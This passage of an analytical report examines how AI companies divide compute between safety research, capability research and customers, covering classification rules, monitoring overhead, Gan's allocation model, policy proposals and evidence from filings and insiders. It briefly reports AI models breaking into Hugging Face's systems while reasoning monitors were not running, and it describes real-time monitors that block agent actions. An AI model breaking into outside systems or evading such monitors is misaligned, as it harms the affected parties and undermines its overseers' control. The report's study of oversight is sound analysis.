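- The rule should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it applies.

They point out that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would be very crude but would meet all three. They reject this rule because they think companies should be able to use the compute that the limit frees up to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their classification therefore leaves some work out of the capabilities total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these categories cause too many disputes, they would consider dropping one or both, which would put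 that work back under the limit.

When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, because companies would exploit any gap. If a company could relabel a tenth of its capability research as safety research, a limit would be much weaker and the safety share would rise. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which avoids much argument about small experiments.

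False positives would hurt safety teams, however. Under a limit on capabilities compute, a safety project misclassified as capabilities work would have to compete with the company's next model for a shrinking pool, and it would probably lose. The rule is safer to use for measuring compute than for rationing it, because a safety share based on it is a low estimate and readers can treat it as one.

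A company also can't calculate its safety share by subtracting capability research from 100 percent. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research and the customer traffic that feeds training use 66 percent of compute. The remaining 34 percent is mostly ordinary customer traffic and idle chips.

Alignment training is the hardest case to classify in practice, because much of it makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Under Dean and Larsen's proposed rule for mixed work, it counts as capabilities compute, and Anthropic leaves such work out of its 6 percent. Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives also favors counting it as capabilities compute, unless the training is narrow enough to have little effect on capabilities. Mixed training can use a lot of compute. If a company spends 6 percent of its research compute on pure safety work and another 10 percent on mixed training,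 its safety share is 6 percent without the mixed training and 16 percent with it.

Under the strict rule, a safety method that turns out to be commercially useful drops out of the safety share just when the company starts to use it widely. Another test is whether the company would have run the job even if it had no effect on safety. It would have for most training that makes a chatbot more obedient, so counting that training as safety would only add work that customers were already paying for. But this test requires judging the company's motives, and reasonable experts would often disagree. A more practical solution is to report mixed work on its own line, so that readers can include it in the safety share or leave it out.

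Evaluations are easier to classify if the company tracks how it uses the results. A test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack is safety work when the company uses the result to decide whether to release the model. The same test becomes capability research if engineers use the scores to choose between training methods, or train on the model's successful attempts. Dean and Larsen's log has a field that records whether an evaluation job feeds into training. That field would show when engineers train on the successful attempts, but not when a manager reads the scores and changes next month's plans.

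It helps to separate developing a misuse filter from running it. Developing a better filter is safety research, and it usually takes little compute because filters are small models. Running the filter on every customer's request takes much more. A company that counts running the filter as safety research can report a rising safety share in any year when traffic grows faster than the rest of its compute, even if it runs no new experiments.

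### When monitoring counts

Companies now also monitor their own AI agents, which write code and run experiments on internal systems. Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Other monitors review agents' past actions and flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to human reviewers. A monitor has to examine all the ordinary actions to find the few bad ones, so it uses more compute as the agents do more work.

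OpenAI reported an overhead of about 20 percent for its new monitoring system. That figure applies only to the work the system covers, which is the company's riskiest. Constantin reported that OpenAI introduced the monitoring after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that it will not bill customers for it. OpenAI has not published how much work the system covers.

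Take a company that uses 100 units of compute, 70 of them for research, with 6 percent of the research compute going to safety. That gives safety research 4.2 units. The company then introduces monitoring with a 20 percent overhead.

| Units of work monitored | Total with monitoring | Share of safety research alone | Share of safety research plus monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
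| 10 | 102 | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| 40 | 108 | 3.9% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 120 | 3.5% | 20.2% |

If the company monitored everything, it could announce a safety share of 20 percent, the figure OpenAI promised in 2023, while its safety researchers still had 4.2 units. If it couldn't get 20 more units of chips, it would have to fit the monitoring into the 100 it has, and cutting every use in proportion would reduce safety research to 3.5 units.

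There is still a good argument for counting monitoring as safety work. It uses chips, customers don't pay for it, and it may prevent more harm in the near future than an equal amount of interpretability research. A company that skipped it to save compute would be less safe. But companies need monitoring partly because they do risky research, so a safety share that includes monitoring can rise because a company is doing more of that research.

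Dean and Larsen's log has a separate type of entry for monitoring, with a pointer to the job being monitored. A company could use these entries to divide its monitoring compute among customer traffic, capability research and safety research. It could then publish separate figures for safety research and monitoring, and an outsider would need only the first to see whether safety researchers had gained or lost chips.

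## Deciding how much compute safety gets and who gives it up

At a large AI company, a few executives decide how many chips the safety researchers get. Several proposals would require them to give safety a minimum amount of compute or to cap the amount used for capability research. Gan's model compares the cost of taking chips for safety from customers with the cost of taking them from capability research.

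### How executives divide the chips

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described in an autumn 2025 podcast interview how the company divides its compute. Altman and Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, set the split between products and research. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share among projects. Day to day, a small team finds projects that are winding down and gives their chips to new ones. Safety researchers at OpenAI therefore compete for compute mainly with other researchers.

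In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and that those working on anything other than language models often got too little or nothing. One senior employee told the newspaper they had "always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets", according to The American Bazaar. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that foundational research was still central and took most of the company's compute. Both could be right, because the main bets are research too. Chen didn't say how much of the foundational research was about safety. OpenAI's Superalignment safety team had similar requests refused two years before the Financial Times report, according to Fortune.

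OpenAI president Greg Brockman doubts that the world will ever have enough compute to meet demand, and he suggested that the company with the most will win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. In another 2026 interview, he named a personal assistant and an agent that can do difficult work as the top product priorities. OpenAI didn't have enough compute for both, so it moved chips away from its video generator, Sora, according to Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* describes video generation as shut down. A company that shuts down or cuts back a famous product to free chips is unlikely to have many to spare for a safety team.

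Serving customers can also take chips away from research. In late 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 drew a lot of attention away from OpenAI, Brockman said that demand for OpenAI's products had been competing with its research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* treats this as something of an excuse for falling behind. Even if it was an excuse, the pressure is real and affects safety and capability researchers alike.

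OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes the company's growth as a loop in which compute makes better research possible, research improves the products, the products bring in revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. A manager who ranks compute requests by what they add to this loop will usually put safety research near the bottom. Much of its benefit comes from preventing harm, often to people who aren't customers, so it adds little to revenue unless accidents become expensive for the company.

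Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its prospectus, as quoted by Gan. It also calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Customers have wanted more compute than Anthropic could sell them, and Gan infers that the company values using a chip for research above the revenue that chip would earn from customers. Anthropic's priorities also depend on its competitors. When it published its July figures, it said it would expect those priorities to shift if companies coordinated a slowdown.

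Less is public about Google and Meta. Google rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, so its researchers compete for compute with cloud customers as well as with Google's own products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in July 2025 that the company's new superintelligence lab would have more compute per researcher than any competitor. Such a promise helps with hiring, much as OpenAI's 20 percent promise helped it keep researchers, but it commits no compute to safety.

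### Whether safety researchers could use more chips

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason to spend more on safety now than a few years ago. He writes that models in 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little about these dangers by studying them. Today's models do both, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He also fears that safety work is falling behind, because AI systems now help build their successors and capabilities have grown much faster since the summer of 2026.

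According to *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), some safety research needs a lot of compute up front to solve scientific problems, and some needs it continuously, for instance to run better monitors. The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also published Dean and Larsen's proposal.

One reply is that safety research is short of people and ideas, so extra chips would go unused. Human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow", according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. More chips also might not have solved the problem of protecting the mental health of users who had become emotionally attached to ChatGPT. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on model policy, saw that task as "impossible" and left for Anthropic after being given it, according to The American Bazaar.

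But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* mentions the scarcity of human researchers as a reason to automate alignment research. Automated researchers run on chips, so compute would then provide labour as well as experiments. The objection about the shortage of people gets weaker as AI systems take over more of the research, although someone still has to check their work, and a lack of people may limit that checking for some time.

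A second objection is that safety results can speed up capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes a spillover of one fifth, so that giving 25 percent of a company's compute to safety would help capabilities as much as giving another 5 percent to capability research. Gan assumes the same fraction in the cases where he allows for spillover. The true figure probably varies a great deal between, say, a study of deception and a better method of training models to follow instructions.

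The AI Futures Project would discourage companies from doing capability work on their safety compute by requiring them to publish the code and results of everything they run on it. A company would pay for any such work alone while its competitors shared the benefit, so it would be better off doing that work elsewhere. The drawback is that safety researchers may avoid the company's production code so as not to leak it, which would make their experiments less relevant to the real model. The group would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and would let auditors approve others case by case.

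The objection that executives probably take most seriously is that a company that gives up too much capability research falls behind its competitors, and its safety researchers end up studying models that no longer matter much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices than one in second place can, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he sees little to gain from racing to spread them.

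The competition argument deserves more weight when the cut to capability research is larger. A company that stopped this research would certainly fall behind, but in Gan's model, a company that gave up a tenth of it would be delayed by less than three weeks over a year and a half.

### How Gan's model works

Gan models a takeoff period in which AI goes from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Throughout the period, the modeled company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

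Capability research gets faster with more compute, but with diminishing returns:

research pace = research productivity of the current model × √(research share × total compute)

Total compute doubles every six months, and the productivity of the models that help with the research rises tenfold over the period. The pace of research scales with the square root of the compute it gets, so a company that halves its research share still works at 71 percent of its former pace.

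Safety research produces knowledge that makes everything afterwards less dangerous:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

Gan measures knowledge by the risk it removes. At the 5 percent share, about eight months of work halves the risk from then on. The first ½ in the formula represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff notice in models already in use. The term with the second ½ grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling safety compute speeds up learning by only about 21 percent.

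The risk that people permanently lose control of AI increases with its capability. Half of that risk comes from having a dangerous model around, so it grows with every month the company spends at that capability level. The other half comes from moving to a stronger model and doesn't depend on how quickly the company does so. Slowing down therefore raises risk because the company spends longer with each dangerous model, but also lowers it because safety researchers know more by the time the next one arrives.

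Customers value both the amount of compute they get and the quality of the model, again with a square root, so their last few chips are worth less than their first.

### From 5 to 10 percent

Suppose the company doubles its safety share to 10 percent and keeps it there. If the five points come from capability research, research drops from 50 to 45 percent and its pace changes by a factor of

√(45 ÷ 50) = 0.949

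which is a fall of about 5 percent. If the five points come from customers, they drop from 45 to 40 percent and lose 5 ÷ 45, or 11 percent, of their compute. They lose only about 6 percent of the value, because √(40 ÷ 45) = 0.943.

Gan reports other cases in detail, but his equations also give the full results of this one:

| | Customers give up 5 points | Capability research gives up 5 points |
|---|---|---|
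| Research, safety and customer shares | 50, 10 and 40% | 45, 10 and 45% |
| End of the takeoff period | Month 18.0 | Month 18.6 |
| Speed of safety learning | 21% faster | 21% faster |
| Value customers lose, if they can use research's chips afterwards | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| Value customers lose, if they can't | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Probability of catastrophe (75% before the change) | 65% | 63% |

The losses are percentages of all the value customers would have received during the takeoff period.

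Customers lose something even when capability research gives up the compute, because better models reach them later. They may also wait longer for capability research's chips. In Gan's model, the company no longer needs capability research once the takeoff period ends, so those chips can go to customers. If customers can use all of them, their share of compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent, and a 0.6-month delay postpones a very large gain. If they can't, perhaps because the company built the chips into clusters suited to training, they lose much less from the delay.

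Taking the compute from research reduces risk slightly more, since the delay gives safety researchers more time. But if customers can use the freed chips, it costs them almost twice as much.

If a fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities, taking the five points from research slows capability research by 4 percent instead of 5. Taking them from customers speeds it up by 1 percent, so a company could double its safety share and reach dangerous capabilities slightly sooner than if it had left the share unchanged.

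### Who should pay

To choose between the two sources, Gan compares how much risk each removes per unit of value that customers lose. His main case allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the value of the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers at a constant rate, safety gets 14.8 percent of compute and customers keep 35.2 percent.

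Who should give up the next bit of compute for safety then depends on how much of the company's compute customers can use after the takeoff period. The break-even point is 63.5 percent. If customers can use more than that, finishing on time is valuable to them, and the safety compute should come from their share. If they can use less, a delay does little harm, and the safety compute should come from capability research.

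The break-even point rises with the amount of safety compute. The more compute customers have given up, the more they value what remains, so each further cut loses more value. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of the value of the takeoff period, taking compute from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip that capability research frees.

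In the main case, when safety gets compute matters more than where the compute comes from. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss to customers, the best schedule Gan found lowers it to 51 percent. Under that schedule, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share in steps to 5 percent, which it reaches around month 15 at full speed. Customers lose less when compute goes to safety early because the company's models are still comparatively weak, and what researchers learn early reduces risk for the rest of the period. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

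### What these results assume

None of these probabilities is an estimate of the real danger. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example". To put a number on how well safety research works, he used the group's guess that strict risk regulation would reduce the 75 percent to 40 percent, and he treated that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from these two guesses and the form of his equations.

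In Gan's model, the benefit of safety compute depends heavily on how effective safety research is assumed to be. When Gan halves that effectiveness and leaves the underlying danger unchanged, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 94 percent to 88 percent. At a quarter of the effectiveness, the same share lowers it from 98 percent to 97 percent. If current safety methods barely work, Gan's equations imply that giving safety more compute would reduce the risk very little.

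He also assumes in the main case that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If it continues at full strength afterwards, catastrophe is almost certain with or without the extra safety compute.

The question of who should pay is less sensitive to the size of the danger. The 63.5 percent threshold is the same whether the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 percent or 25, and it barely moves with the length of the takeoff period. It depends mainly on other assumptions:

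- If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, it should pay whatever customers can use afterwards, because losing one point hardly slows it. If it starts with less than 42 percent, customers should pay.
- Faster diminishing returns to research compute also make a cut cheaper. If the pace rises with roughly the cube root of compute instead of the square root, the threshold is already close to the point where research should always pay.
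- If nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, research should pay, because slowing it gives people time to learn, while extra safety chips add little.
- If the value to customers grows with the fourth root of their compute instead of the square root, the threshold rises to 240 percent. Customers can never have more than 100 percent, so research should always pay. With a power of three quarters, it falls to 43 percent.

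The last of these depends partly on a judgement about what customers' use of AI is worth to society, so measuring chips can't settle it. The first is easier to check. Gan cites estimates that research took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. These fall on both sides of his 64 percent threshold. He concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that its research share has probably risen above 64 percent since then, so any extra safety compute there should come from capability research. This is plausible, but the figure he relies on includes free users and internal use as well as research, so the actual research share may still be below 64 percent.

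The company in Gan's model also has no preferences of its own, and a regulator makes the decisions. Gan represents the company's competitors only by a 12-month limit on any delay. The model therefore can't show whether a real company would accept the cheaper option.

### What the proposals would fix

The main proposals set limits on different things. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that the US government require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. In November, Dean and Larsen proposed capping capability research instead, and based their estimates on a cap of 15 percent.

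The table applies each proposal to a company that starts with Gan's shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. The last column uses his square root, which may be unreliable for cuts this large.

| Proposal | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research for safety | 37% | 18% | 45% | 14% slower |
| Minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 5% | 25% | 70% | 68% slower |
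| Cap of 15% on capability research | 15% | The company decides | The company decides | 45% slower |

The first row is a rough conversion because Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote about budgets, which include salaries. A company could spend a third of its budget on safety by hiring many safety researchers and giving them few chips. "Ethical use" is also broader than safety research as this table counts it.

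Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, capability research gives up 45 of its 50 percentage points, and customers gain 25. The group wants capability research to slow down, while Gan counts delay as a harm to customers, and this disagreement explains most of the difference between its proposal and his main result. The 68 percent slowdown also leaves out the help that safety research would give to capabilities. With that help included, at the level the group itself assumes, the slowdown would be about 55 percent.

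The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked. The starting level is meant to be low enough to do no harm even if a company in effect spent it all on capability research. It may still be more than Anthropic gives safety now, because Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute alone. The group also recommends pilots with minimums of 5 to 20 percent. Companies could meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, though most of these can study only open models.

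The compute minimum for customers needs its own rule because a company could sell compute to a friendly firm that generates training data and sells it back, or could train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither.

A cap on capability research doesn't guarantee that safety gets any compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research and the customer traffic that feeds it fall from 66 to 20 percent of compute. Of the 46 points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to filters against misuse and 7 to other research, which rises from 4 to 11 percent. The company could have given all 46 points to customers and still kept within the cap. But a cap has the advantage that inspectors only have to recognise capability research. Under a minimum for safety, they have to decide whether what a company calls safety research really is that, unless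 publication makes the question unimportant. Dean and Larsen would have an auditor check the figures.

Other proposals don't set a fixed share of compute for safety. IFP, a Washington think tank, would encourage companies to move resources from automated AI research to deployment or safety, but only once that research passes a threshold of severe risk. The AI Futures Project's favourite option, if governments could do it well, is a limit on risk, for example a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe. Each company would devote whatever resources it needed to stay under the limit. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models and have auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety.

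Amodei believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if slower development gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities and they spent that time on alignment. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, with safety still at 5 percent of compute. Doubling safety's share to 10 percent for the whole takeoff period reduces it only to 63 or 65 percent. However, the value of the extra year is one of the guesses Gan started from.

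Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that a year or two is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States could get that much time only through an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible. Dean and Larsen estimate that their 15 percent cap, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year, which they call most likely insufficient.

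People who want the same amount of safety work still disagree about when a company should do it. The AI Futures Project worries that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and the models can do more of the safety research themselves. Gan finds that safety compute should come early, as should most cuts to capability research. The disagreement is largely about whether safety research gets more productive as models improve. Gan assumes in his main case that it doesn't. He calculates that the productivity of safety compute would have to rise more than threefold during the takeoff period to reverse the advantage of early safety compute over customer use. Amodei thinks researchers could learn little from the models of 2023 but can learn a great deal from today's, which suggests that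 increases of that size are possible.

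## What outsiders can establish without access to the company

A government that wanted to set a minimum for safety compute or a cap on compute for capability research would first need to know how companies divide their compute now. Companies seldom publish this, so outsiders rely on securities filings, estimates of total compute, published research and accounts from current and former staff. Filings and estimates are the most reliable of these, but they cover only total spending and chips. Almost everything known about safety's share comes from insiders or from what companies choose to announce.

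### Anthropic's securities filing

The best public evidence on how an AI company spends its compute budget is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Investors can sue a company that misstates something important in such a document, so its figures are more trustworthy than those in a blog post. But Anthropic notes on the cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that the contents may still change.

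Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the same months, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports. Dividing one by the other gives the limit that Gan derives from the filing:

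paying customers' share of compute spending ≤ 2.4 ÷ 8.945 = 27 percent

So at least 73 percent went to something other than paying customers. Gan's minimum for 2025 is 62 percent. The customer figure is an upper limit, presumably because cost of revenue usually includes expenses besides chips.

Gan points out that the 73 percent includes free users and the staff's own use of Claude, so research's share is smaller. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts research at more than half of the bill. Anthropic estimates that safety work used 6 percent of research compute in one July week. If research took between 50 and 73 percent of the bill, safety work used roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of all the company's compute. This assumes that the week was typical and that a dollar buys about the same compute everywhere in the company.

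The second assumption is weak because a share of spending can differ greatly from a share of chip-hours, even when it is close to the share of arithmetic. If A100s rent for $1 an hour and H100s for $3, a team that rents A100s gets three times as many chip-hours per dollar as one that rents H100s, but about the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic.

News reports about the filing can also mislead. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, which is more than its entire compute bill for those months. The figure is probably the whole research budget, including salaries. Someone who added it to the $2.4 billion would conclude that research took 80 percent of compute.

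The numbers also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November and that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Compute costs rose to 58 percent of revenue that quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That is about $9.9 billion, consistent with the "nearly $10 billion" in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You). Anthropic spent more on compute in those three months than in the previous six, and it may have divided the new chips quite differently from the old ones.

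None of the published analyses of the filing mentions safety's share of compute. Gan used the accounts to work out how Anthropic divides its compute, but he couldn't separate safety research from the rest of the 73 percent. Anthropic doesn't list safety as a separate use of its "fungible pool" of compute, so safety probably has no line in the accounts either. Anthropic names the chip families it uses, according to Forlini, but the analyses don't count chips by generation or identify which ones are used for research.

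The word "fungible" is also in tension with Anthropic's warning about unsuitable leased hardware. Neither statement is strong evidence about what a safety team gets. The first describes how executives plan, and they can treat two clusters as interchangeable when a researcher can't. The second is a risk factor, a passage where lawyers list things that might go wrong, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has any unsuitable chips.

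A company writing for investors may also want to make its safety work look cheap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety. Companies have the opposite incentive when they address the public or job applicants. If a company publishes a safety share for both audiences, a reader should check whether the two figures agree.

No comparable filing exists for OpenAI, which reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Google and Meta publish corporation-wide accounts that combine their AI labs' chips with those used to choose advertisements or, at Google, to serve cloud customers.

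### Estimates of a company's total compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each leading developer has. For OpenAI, it starts with the power capacity the company disclosed for its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay for installation. It then divides the capacity by the power each chip draws, including its share of the server and other equipment. That total is about 1,453 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for one GPU in a GB200.

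A megawatt can therefore run 688 H100s or 478 GB200 GPUs, which are equivalent to about 1,210 H100s. After small corrections, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at 1,950 megawatts. That would be 1.34 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. With the assumed mix of chips, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

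As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill by the rental price of chips and got 1.64 million, close to its other estimate. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | The company's own power figures |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | A competitor's memo, cloud bills and one very large campus |
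| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its known data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps a little under 2 million | A guess at its part of Google's chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably fewer than OpenAI | A guess at its part of Meta's chips |

The Anthropic estimate depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small. The memo's figure would put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent as large. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including that much of the capacity arrived late in the year and that Anthropic's chips are cheaper. For Google, Epoch AI relies on the company's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which also sells access to Google's own models.

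Even a perfect estimate of a company's total compute would not show how the company divides it. A cluster's electricity bill, for example, doesn't depend on which department submits the jobs. Subtracting the other uses from the total wouldn't work either, because the uncertainty is too large. The range for OpenAI's total is 940,000 H100-equivalents wide, while a safety share of 5 percent would be 87,000. Epoch AI breaks down three companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but it has no category for safety.

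Knowing a company's total compute lets outsiders convert a percentage into an amount. OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so a fifth was about 20,000. If OpenAI had set aside that fifth for alignment, it would have amounted to a little over 1 percent of the company's compute by the end of 2025. This calculation uses the December 2023 total in place of what OpenAI had secured in July 2023.

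### What published research proves

A company that publishes a safety study must have run the experiments in it, so the study sets a minimum for the company's safety compute:

safety chip-hours ≥ chips × hours per run × number of runs

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of interpretability tools, took roughly 60,000 H100-hours. To turn this into a minimum share, the reader should divide by the largest total the company could have had. Two million H100-equivalents is certainly more than DeepMind had in 2024, when it released the tools:

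60,000 ÷ (2,000,000 × 8,760) = 0.0003 percent

DeepMind therefore gave safety at least 0.0003 percent of its compute that year, but a minimum this low is nearly useless. Gemma Scope is among the largest interpretability projects that any company has published, and a thousand projects of the same size would raise the minimum to only 0.3 percent.

The true share could be far higher, because a company doesn't publish most of what it runs. Researchers leave out failed experiments and many preliminary ones, and many tests of unreleased models never become papers. Companies also withhold some results to protect trade secrets and others because describing a weakness would help attackers. An outsider who sees few publications therefore can't tell whether the company did little safety research or disclosed little of it. Publications may also fall from one year to the next because the safety budget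 shrank or because the company's lawyers became more cautious.

The minimum can occasionally be too high, because some papers have university co-authors who ran the experiments on their own chips, and some work that a company labels as safety mainly improves its products. Readers should check whose chips were used before counting a paper.

The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish everything they run on safety compute, which would bring the minimum outsiders can establish much closer to the true amount. Companies would also have to list the chips and run times, which many industry papers omit.

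Published research is better evidence of whether safety researchers have access to suitable chips than of how much compute they get. A single study of a company's best model proves that someone in safety had chips that could run it, which neither a filing nor an estimate of total compute can show. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4's internal features is one example.

Accident reports sometimes show that a safety job wasn't running. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company acknowledged that the monitors that read the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the admission in its September update. The admission establishes a gap in monitoring that no figure for total compute would have revealed, but not that OpenAI left the monitors off to save chips.

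### Several unnamed insiders against a company's denial

Without access to the company, outsiders can get direct information about safety teams' share of compute only from staff, who usually speak anonymously while the company denies their account. How much weight to give the number of staff who say the same thing depends on where each of them got the information.

Suppose four insiders say that safety got less than 2 percent of a company's compute. A reader starts at even odds and thinks each insider is twice as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. If the insiders reached the conclusion separately, the odds that it is true are 2⁴ = 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If all four are repeating one colleague's estimate, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Most real cases lie somewhere between, because people on the same team talk to each other.

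Insiders are also more reliable about what they could observe directly. A researcher knows how many chips the team could use, how long jobs waited and which requests managers refused. Few researchers know the company's total, which they would need to calculate their team's share. A researcher's statement that "we had 500 A100s" is therefore better evidence than "we had 1 percent", unless the researcher had also seen the company's budget. A claim about motive, such as that executives were saving the good chips for products, is weaker still, unless the source was present when the executives decided.

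People who left unhappy are more likely to talk to reporters than satisfied people who stayed. Four critics from a team of thirty could be the only four who thought the compute was inadequate. This bias weakens a claim that the team had too little compute much more than a claim about how many chips it had, since the satisfied members had the same chips.

The denial needs equally close reading, because a spokesperson who says that the company "disputes" an account may be rejecting the number, the motive or one adjective. A denial carries more weight if it includes a different figure, and more still if the company also states the total and the period. The company has the records and could publish the safety share without revealing how many chips it has. If it keeps denying the claim for years without giving a number, that is some evidence for the insiders' account, but only modest evidence,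 because lawyers often advise silence when a lawsuit is possible.

By these standards, the insiders are probably right that the Superalignment team's share of compute was very small. The exact figure of 1 to 2 percent is less certain, since one person may have worked it out and told the rest.

Court cases can produce better evidence because witnesses testify under oath and judges can order a company to hand over documents. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain. Neither fact establishes how many chips safety researchers had. Lawyers ask about what matters to their case, and Florida's suit gives them a better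 reason to request the allocation records because it includes the claim about 1 to 2 percent. The public still might not learn the answer if the judge seals the documents or the parties settle.

### Protection for staff who report a broken promise

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers, or silencing them by contract. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helps with a biological weapon or escapes its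 developer's control.

The protection has three limits that matter for a dispute about compute:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models before release probably qualifies. An interpretability researcher may not, and neither does a contractor.
- It covers reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover talking to a journalist, which is how most of what is known about OpenAI's safety compute came out.
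- A broken promise about compute isn't on the list by itself. The employee would have to argue that the shortage creates a catastrophic danger, or that the company lied about how it manages one.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send each person who files one a monthly update on what they are doing about it. A researcher could use this channel to report that the company skipped a dangerous-capability test for lack of chips, but could hardly use it just to ask for more chips.

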